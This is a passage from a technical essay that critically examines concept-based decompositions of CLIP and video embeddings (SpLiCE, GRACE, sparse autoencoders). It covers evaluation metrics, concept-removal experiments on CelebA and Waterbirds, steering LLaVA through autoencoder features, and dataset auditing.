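Bhalla and colleagues believe that CLIP encodes the meaning of an image together with non-semantic "noise", and that SpLiCE leaves out the noise. That would explain why accuracy is high while the cosine similarity is low. "Non-semantic" has to mean irrelevant to what the image shows, because the explanation would be true by definition if the term only meant "not expressible in the vocabulary".

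The retrieval results are hard to reconcile with this. Information that helps match a photograph with its caption is semantic by any ordinary standard, yet SpLiCE's recall on Flickr30k is little more than half of CLIP's. Some of that loss comes from keeping the list of concepts short. But Uselis and colleagues found that most of the information linking a colour to its object lies outside the sum of concepts, so a longer list of the same kind wouldn't recover everything.

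Zero-shot accuracy can't support the noise explanation because it doesn't measure the losses in question. SpLiCE builds its reconstructions from text embeddings, and zero-shot classification compares those reconstructions with text embeddings. Image content in directions that text embeddings rarely use, like the third coordinate in the dog and cat example, could disappear without affecting the score.

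Another possible explanation is that short sums of words from the vocabulary can't come close to the image embeddings. The full vocabulary probably spans them, given the results with 512 concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues also rebuilt image embeddings with a cosine of 0.993 using an autoencoder that had learned its atoms only from captions, though with about 1,200 features active. More words of the same sort don't seem to help, since SpLiCE's cosine on CIFAR100 was the same with 5,000 words as with 10,000, but longer phrases or specialist terms might.

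The remaining candidate is the modality gap. SpLiCE's centring removes the constant difference between images and text, but the direction for a single concept may also differ between the two. Lee and colleagues found a cosine of 0.58 between the image and text directions for baseball, using autoencoders that had already taken out a constant offset of their own. To see what this would do to SpLiCE, suppose that an image consists of n equally strong concepts with perpendicular directions dᵢ, and that each word points partly the right way and partly in a direction eᵢ of its own:

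$$z=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad c_i=\rho\,d_i+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e_i$$

If the eᵢ are perpendicular to everything else, the equal-weight sum of the n correct words has a cosine of exactly ρ with the image, however many concepts there are. With ρ = 0.58, a perfect list of words would do about as well as 15 random vectors. The result that Bhalla and colleagues found can therefore arise without noise or missing words. Most of the features that the Kempner Institute learned from image and text embeddings together belonged to one modality or the other, which gives this account some support.

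The best direct evidence comes from a video test in which Peirone and colleagues varied GRACE's components. Given a description and five clips from different videos, the task was to pick the matching clip. Accuracy with the original embeddings was 84.9%.

| Version of GRACE | Vocabulary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word atoms left in place | 700 | 75.9% |
| Word atoms rotated towards the videos | 700 | 81.4% |
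| Any linear map of the word atoms | 700 | 81.3% |
| Word atoms rotated | 2,139 | 82.1% |

Rotating the word vectors recovers 5.4 of the 9 points lost, while tripling the vocabulary adds only 0.7, so on this test misalignment between words and videos caused more of the loss than missing words did. A less constrained map does no better than the rotation, so the last few points must have some other cause. The result may overstate how much misalignment affects SpLiCE, because GRACE doesn't subtract the two means first, and a rotation can correct some of what centring would have fixed.

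### A test that would separate the explanations

One could change SpLiCE's dictionary in two ways, keeping the number of concepts per image fixed, and then look directly at the remainder z − ẑ. For the first change, each word's text embedding would give way to the average embedding of many images that show the thing, so that the words stay the same but the atoms come from the image side. For the second, the dictionary would gain longer phrases and specialist names. The three explanations predict different outcomes:

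| | Noise | Missing words | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms from images, same words | Cosine stays low | Small gain | Large gain |
| Longer phrases and rarer names | Cosine stays low | Large gain | Small gain |
| Probe on the remainder | Finds no content | Finds content that has no word in the list | Finds content that the list already names |

The l1 penalty leaves the remainder with a dot product of λ with every atom in use, so a probe could detect the chosen concepts from that alone. Refitting their weights without the penalty would remove this trace. The averages also need careful interpretation, because images of dogs tend to contain grass too, and an average over them may reflect both.

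Bhalla and colleagues don't report results for image-side atoms or for a probe on the remainder. The closest thing to image-side atoms is the set of property vectors that Uselis and colleagues averaged from image embeddings. Sums of these vectors explained only 30% of the variance, a cosine of about 0.55, when there were no separate vectors for each position. Image-side atoms might therefore still leave a large remainder, part of which would encode where things are in the picture.

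## Whether the named concepts are the ones the model uses

A list of concepts can describe a photograph well without reflecting how the model represents it, and vice versa. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the photographs in ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every photograph showed a real person. The concept may still reflect how CLIP represents these photographs, since many captions that mention kimonos may also mention dolls. A person rating the list against the photographs would mark it down for including "doll", even if CLIP does use that concept.

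Finding a concept in an embedding also doesn't show that anything depends on it. To show that, someone has to change the concept and see how the output changes. Most published tests don't do this, and those that do can only show how later steps, such as a classifier, use the embedding, not how the image encoder produced it.

### Ratings by people

The SpLiCE user study used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, all of which the models had classified correctly. Each explanation listed the six most important concepts. Participants compared SpLiCE's lists with those of IP-OMP and a label-free concept bottleneck model, and rated them from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction and informativeness.

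Bhalla and colleagues report that SpLiCE beat both methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness, at a significance threshold of 0.01. They don't claim a significant difference for relevance to the prediction, which is the only one of the three questions that is about the model. They don't give the number of participants.

A significant result on that question would still have been weak evidence. When CLIP labels a goldfinch correctly, any good description of a goldfinch looks relevant to the prediction, so six words from a person who knew nothing about CLIP would probably get high ratings too. Photographs that the model got wrong would make a better test, because a list of concepts that explains why CLIP mistook a goldfinch for a lemon has to differ from a good description of the bird.

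The user studies of CEDAR and the monosemanticity score do not test whether anything in the model depends on the concepts.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A sparse autoencoder's concepts would be more convincing if retraining it gave the same ones. Rocchi and colleagues write that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size, initialisation or training schedule lead to very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. They cite two 2025 papers for this, *Archetypal SAE* by Thomas Fel and colleagues and *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose.

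Suppose a collection contains only red apples and green pears. Both a dictionary with the atoms "red", "apple", "green" and "pear" and one with only "red apple" and "green pear" can rebuild every embedding. The second needs fewer active atoms, so a sparsity penalty favours it, even if the model has separate directions for colour and fruit that it would use to represent a green apple. With less extreme data, the two dictionaries could score almost equally, and which one is learned could depend on the random starting point.

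A user who finds a feature for "swimwear" in one run but not in the next has less reason to think that the model itself has such a unit. This instability doesn't prove that the concepts are false, because one run might learn "dog" and another several breeds, and both could be reasonable ways to divide up the same information.

Rocchi and colleagues say that even random dictionaries can achieve similar scores to trained ones on the automatic measures researchers use to rate features. They cite Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), but in that paper, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, the network being explained is random, not the dictionary.

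This is arguably the more worrying result for the question of what a model uses. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still reflect patterns in its input. An autoencoder can turn those patterns into features that look meaningful, so a high score may reflect the data more than the model.

### Agreement with labelled concepts

Rocchi and colleagues propose comparing an autoencoder with a concept bottleneck model trained on labelled concepts. They train both on the same frozen network and check whether the autoencoder's concept cone contains the bottleneck model's concept directions. They don't expect every feature to match a label, because an autoencoder should also find concepts nobody labelled. They call this a partial sanity check, which seems right, since the network may not use the labelled concepts either.

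Their first measure is coverage. For each labelled concept's direction vᵢ, they find the best sparse, non-negative combination of the autoencoder's atoms, v̂ᵢ, and compute

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_i\|\hat v_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}$$

Coverage near 1 means the atoms together can rebuild almost all of the labelled directions, even if no single atom matches a concept. The alignment score measures how well individual atoms match, and it is the mean of two averages. The first is each atom's strongest correlation with any labelled direction, averaged over the atoms. The second is the same calculation for activations across images. The correlations ignore sign, so an atom that points exactly away from a concept counts as a perfect match, which is odd for a method built on non-negative weights.

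Two further measures use the activations. R² is the share of variance in the labelled concepts' scores that a linear regression can predict from all the autoencoder's features. For each image, the F1 score compares the 20 strongest labelled concepts with the labelled concepts that best match the 20 strongest features.

The experiments use ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and DINOv2, none of which is CLIP. The data are ImageNet and CUB, a set of bird photographs. These are the results for the ViT, for a trained TopK autoencoder and one with random weights:

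| | CUB, trained | CUB, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| R² | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Alignment | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The random dictionary scores much higher on coverage. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random atoms spread out in all directions and so have a larger cone. Wendel's theorem supports this. If there are twice as many random directions as dimensions, as in this test, their non-negative combinations have an even chance of filling the entire space, and with many more directions they almost certainly do. Coverage would then be 1 for any set of concepts if only the sparsity penalty did not lower it. High coverage alone is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

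The other three measures clearly favour the trained autoencoder on ImageNet, but the evidence on CUB is much weaker. CUB has 168 usable attributes, so 20 picked at random would have an F1 score of about 0.12, compared with 0.13 for the trained autoencoder.

R² on CUB can be misleading as well. For ResNet-50, it is 1.0000 at most sparsity levels when the autoencoder has 8,192 features, but about 0.95 with 4,096. CUB has about 6,000 training images, and a regression with more inputs than images can usually fit its data perfectly. The scores look like those of a regression fitted and scored on the same images.

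When Rocchi and colleagues kept the trained autoencoder but replaced the labelled concepts with a random bottleneck model, alignment on CUB with ResNet-50 fell from 0.083 to 0.040 and F1 fell from 0.092 to 0.011. So the autoencoder matches real attributes better than it matches arbitrary directions.

The labels limit how much this can show. On both datasets, Rocchi and colleagues use a majority vote to assign the same concepts to every image in a class. If most photographs of a species show a curved beak, a photograph with the beak hidden is also labelled as showing one. A feature that recognises the species can then predict all of its attributes without representing any of them. On ImageNet, the 3,545 concepts also come from a vision-language model's annotations, so they reflect human judgment only indirectly.

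### The best sparsity and width

Rocchi and colleagues report a "sweet spot" for sparsity with roughly 1–5% of the features active. Their text gives the range as 0.01–0.05%, but their results list the same numbers as fractions. For the ViT on ImageNet, which has 3,072 features, the range means about 30 to 150 active features per image, and a list of 30 is just about short enough to read. Coverage rises from 0.04 with 0.5% of features active to 0.66 with 1.2% and 0.91 with 5%, while the activations match the labelled concepts best at 1.2%.

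They also recommend making the dictionary twice as wide as the embedding, and say that coverage levels off beyond that point. Their own figures for the ViT on ImageNet show otherwise:

| Width, as a multiple of the dimensions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.763 |
| R² | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Activation alignment | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

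Nearly all the gain in coverage comes at widths above the recommended one. Alignment is highest at the narrowest setting and falls as the width increases. Two times is not clearly the best width in this table, so the choice depends on how much one cares about each measure. I would give coverage the least weight, because random dictionaries do so well on it.

The comparison between types of autoencoder has the same difficulty. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU or JumpReLU have much higher coverage on CUB than TopK (0.58 against 0.19 for the ViT), which Rocchi and colleagues count as an advantage. These autoencoders also have higher alignment (0.13 against 0.09), which is better evidence. Coverage also depends on the list of labels. In a test on photographs of huskies and wolves, coverage for one fixed autoencoder was 0.71 with 70 labelled concepts and 0.57 with 35.

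### Different concepts for different activities

Peirone and colleagues test whether a method describes different activities with different concepts, a property they call disentanglement. They took videos from the 25 most common scenarios in Ego4D, such as cooking and sports, and trained a sparse linear classifier for each scenario on the concept weights. They then looked at how each concept's importance was spread over the classifiers. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of concept i's importance that belongs to scenario j, the score is

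$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{25}P_{ij}\log_{25}P_{ij}$$

A concept that matters for only one scenario scores 1, and one that matters equally for all 25 scores 0. Completeness asks the same question from the other side, and is high if each scenario depends on few concepts. Both appear here as percentages, for GRACE trained without scenario labels:

| | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 86.1 | 72.5 |
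| Disentanglement | 8.9 | 53.4 |
| Completeness | 18.3 | 93.8 |
| Concepts used by the classifiers | 633 | 28.5 |

SpLiCE's score corresponds to a concept whose importance is spread evenly over about 19 scenarios, while GRACE's score corresponds to four or five. The difference can't come from the scenario labels, because this version of GRACE didn't use them.

In the table, GRACE's classifiers use fewer concepts and are less accurate, which may partly be due to the size of GRACE's weights. The classifiers have an l1 penalty on their coefficients, and smaller inputs need larger coefficients to have the same effect. If a concept's typical weight is 0.1, a coefficient of 20 changes the classifier's score by 2. If the typical weight is 0.01, the same change takes a coefficient of 200, with ten times the penalty. Most of GRACE's softmax weights are tiny, so the penalty would produce this pattern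 unless Peirone and colleagues rescaled the inputs, which they don't mention doing.

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of concepts, or tune the penalties until their accuracy matched. In this comparison, SpLiCE's weights contain more information about the activity, but GRACE's classifiers are easier to read.

It's also unclear why a correct account of the model should score highly. "Hand" and "table" are relevant to cooking, carpentry and card games. If the encoder represents hands the same way in all three, an accurate decomposition will use the same concept for all three, and disentanglement will be low. The score measures how useful the concepts are for telling these 25 activities apart more than whether the model uses them.

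### Removing a concept

Interventions come closer to testing use. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and set the weights of "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero. They then measured how well classifiers could still recognise glasses and gender:

| | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
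| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The edit reduces classification accuracy far more for glasses than for gender, so the two concepts carry information specific to glasses. People labeled CelebA by looking at the faces, so this check is independent of the decomposition.

Measuring how much information is left requires comparing the classifiers' accuracy with that of guessing. Only about 6% of faces in CelebA have glasses, so always answering "no glasses" would be right 94% of the time. On a sample like that, deleting a concept that appears mainly on faces with glasses could hardly lower accuracy by 19 points, so the test set was probably more balanced. If half the faces in it had glasses, guessing would score 0.5, and the edit would have removed half of the zero-shot classifier's advantage over guessing and about three quarters of the probe's.

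Synonyms could account for much of the rest, because words such as "sunglasses" or "spectacles" may keep their weights after the edit. Suppose a face has a weight of 0.10 on "eyewear" and 0.04 on "sunglasses", and the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The reconstruction's dot product with "eyewear" is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.132 before the edit and 0.032 after it, so about a quarter remains.

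Deleting the word from the dictionary and solving again would leave more of the concept in place. In the earlier example of a horse photograph, "horse" had a weight of 0.3 and kept "mare" at zero. Without "horse" in the dictionary, "mare" would get a weight of 0.2, restoring most of what was removed. To remove a concept, one therefore has to remove the whole group of related words by editing the weights after solving. Even then, a classifier could use other concepts to guess the missing one. If people with glasses are older on average, "elderly" would still help it guess who wears glasses.

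There is a more basic limit on what the experiment says about CLIP. Both classifiers work on SpLiCE's output, so they can use only what SpLiCE has put into its weights. To test whether CLIP's own prediction depends on the concept, one would subtract the concept from the original embedding instead:

$$z'=z-w_jc_j$$

This leaves the large remainder z − ẑ in place. If it also contains information about glasses, CLIP could still recognise them from z′. Bhalla and colleagues don't report this version. Subtracting a different concept with the same weight would be a useful control, since almost any change to an embedding affects some predictions.

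### Removing a misleading background

Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images mostly show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Their probe on SpLiCE's weights correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. They then removed the concepts "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy rose to 60% for waterbirds on land and fell by only one point for landbirds on land.

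The best evidence that SpLiCE's names can be useful for repair comes from an experiment in which someone read the concepts, guessed which were misleading and deleted them. The classifier then did better on the images where it had failed. The dataset's labels for birds and backgrounds provide an outside check.

The weights are also consistent with how the dataset was made. In the training images, the average weight of "bamboo" is 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test images, where the backgrounds are balanced, it is 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds.

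The probe still misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land after the edit. The list of deleted words is short, and a picture of a forest could also activate words that aren't on it, such as "trees", "jungle" or "leaves". The probe may also have learned to rely on water as a sign of waterbirds, and deleting land concepts doesn't change that. Bhalla and colleagues give no results for birds on water, so we can't tell whether the edit affected them.

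### When removal has little effect

Peirone and colleagues took pairs of similar videos from ConVisBench, set one predicted concept to zero, rescaled the others and measured the similarity of the two videos again. In their examples, SpLiCE's similarity score dropped sharply and GRACE's hardly changed. They see this as an advantage of GRACE, because the videos still had the same location, subject and objects. They show examples rather than an average over many pairs, so it isn't clear how typical the difference is.

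The result follows largely from how the two methods distribute weight, because removing a concept with more weight has a bigger effect. GRACE has a larger vocabulary, and its 50 strongest concepts average only about 1.5% of the weight each. SpLiCE's strongest concept can have a fifth or more of the total, as "wild horses" probably does in the photograph of the foal.

This robustness would be a disadvantage in the CelebA experiment. If deleting "glasses" barely changes a description, the information about glasses must be elsewhere, probably under related words. GRACE's weights should therefore suit someone who worries that a single concept might be wrong, while SpLiCE's should be easier to edit. Neither result shows which method is closer to what the encoder represents. Testing that would require removing the object from the video itself and checking whether the encoder's similarity score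 changes by the amount each method predicts.

### Steering a language model

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests features on a model that had no part in defining them. LLaVA is a multimodal language model that receives many vectors per image from CLIP's image encoder. The paper trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on these vectors, taken from layer 22 of the encoder, and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. For every vector, it set the weight of one chosen feature k to a value α, left the other weights alone and rebuilt the vector:

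$$\hat v=b+\alpha c_k+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jc_j$$

In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. Without intervention, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As α increased on a feature that responds to pencils, the poem began to include attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. The language model was unchanged, so it must have treated the added direction as related to pencils.

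The paper also measured the effect over many features by asking LLaVA, with α at 100, to name what was in the image in exactly one word. It then used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between the answer and the 16 images that most activate the feature. The white-image test covered 1,000 features, and the other test covered ten features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| | Similarity without steering | With steering |
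|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.211 | 0.263 |

A random image and class name score 0.185 on average, and a correct pair scores 0.283. The paper describes the gain from 0.212 to 0.259 as about 22% relative to this range, but 22% is the increase relative to 0.212. The gain is about half of the range.

Using CLIP to judge the results is convenient, but it isn't an independent test because the features also come from CLIP. People could compare LLaVA's answers with the images instead. Still, a separate language model produces the answers, so they are stronger evidence than the SpLiCE edits that something outside the decomposition responds to the concept.

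Adding the feature is enough to make LLaVA mention the concept, but this doesn't show that LLaVA normally relies on that feature when it processes a picture of a pencil. A value of 100 may also be far above anything a real photograph produces, in which case we might not learn much from its response about how it handles ordinary images.

Suppressing a feature can also remove its concept from LLaVA's descriptions. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA originally named the cutting board, knives and strawberries in an image. As the value of a knife feature was lowered below zero, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while it still described the board and strawberries. In a similar test with a laptop, LLaVA first called it a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it.

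These weights are never negative in normal use, so a negative value removes the feature and also subtracts the atom's direction from every vector, including any part of that direction contributed by other features. Setting α to exactly zero would be a cleaner test of whether LLaVA depends on the feature. If LLaVA still detected the knives at zero, other features must also encode that information, as synonyms do in SpLiCE.

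The steering results also don't apply directly to the decompositions of whole-image embeddings, because the experiments used vectors from an earlier layer and an autoencoder with 64 times as many features as dimensions.

### What the concepts reveal about datasets

Many practical uses don't require the concepts to be a correct account of the model. If someone wants to know what is in a million photographs, a good description is enough, and a person can check it by looking at the pictures. Bhalla and colleagues did this for several of their findings, and Peirone and colleagues list similar patterns found with GRACE:

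| Finding | Method | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| "Swimwear" and "bra" in CIFAR100's "woman" class | SpLiCE | Inspection found at least 70 such images out of 600 |
| "Lilac flowers" with monarch butterflies | SpLiCE | Nearly half of the validation images show purple flowers |
| Convertibles and yellow cars by model year | SpLiCE | Trends mostly follow the actual shares |
| "Desert" more common with camels than kangaroos | SpLiCE | None reported |
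| "Tokyo" as the strongest concept for rickshaws | GRACE | None reported |
| "Chile" and "indonesia" with volcanoes | GRACE | None reported |

In the most systematic check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 and compared the average weights of "convertible" and "yellow" with the real percentages of convertibles and yellow cars for each year. The weights have no natural unit, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, but SpLiCE detected a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

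CIFAR100's "man" class also provides a comparison for the swimwear finding. The only clothing words among its 50 most common concepts were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". But Bhalla and colleagues give a manual count only for the women, so the difference between the two classes still depends on SpLiCE's weights.

Finding swimwear in a class doesn't show that a classifier uses it to recognise women. To test that, one could delete the swimwear concepts, as in the Waterbirds experiment, or compare the classifier's accuracy on images of women with and without swimwear. Once SpLiCE has identified swimwear as a candidate, the second test needs no further decomposition. A similar check is possible for Zaigrajew and colleagues' use of Matryoshka features to study gender bias on CelebA, since the dataset labels 40 attributes of every face.

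GRACE's place names are harder to judge. When GRACE assigns "Chile" to a photograph of a volcano, the photograph may have been taken there, or CLIP may associate all volcanoes with Chile because of its training captions. Comparing photographs of volcanoes in Chile and elsewhere would separate the two explanations. GRACE also often activates "casio g" for devices with digital displays, including oscilloscopes, which suggests that some names stand for a broader visual pattern than the words describe.

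Decomposition can also describe how training changes a model, as when *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* applies SpLiCE to trained prompts. The modality gap is less of a concern here, because the embeddings and the atoms both come from the text encoder. But a larger weight on a word after training only shows which way the embedding moved. Testing whether that part of the change improved the classifier would require undoing it for that word alone and measuring accuracy again.
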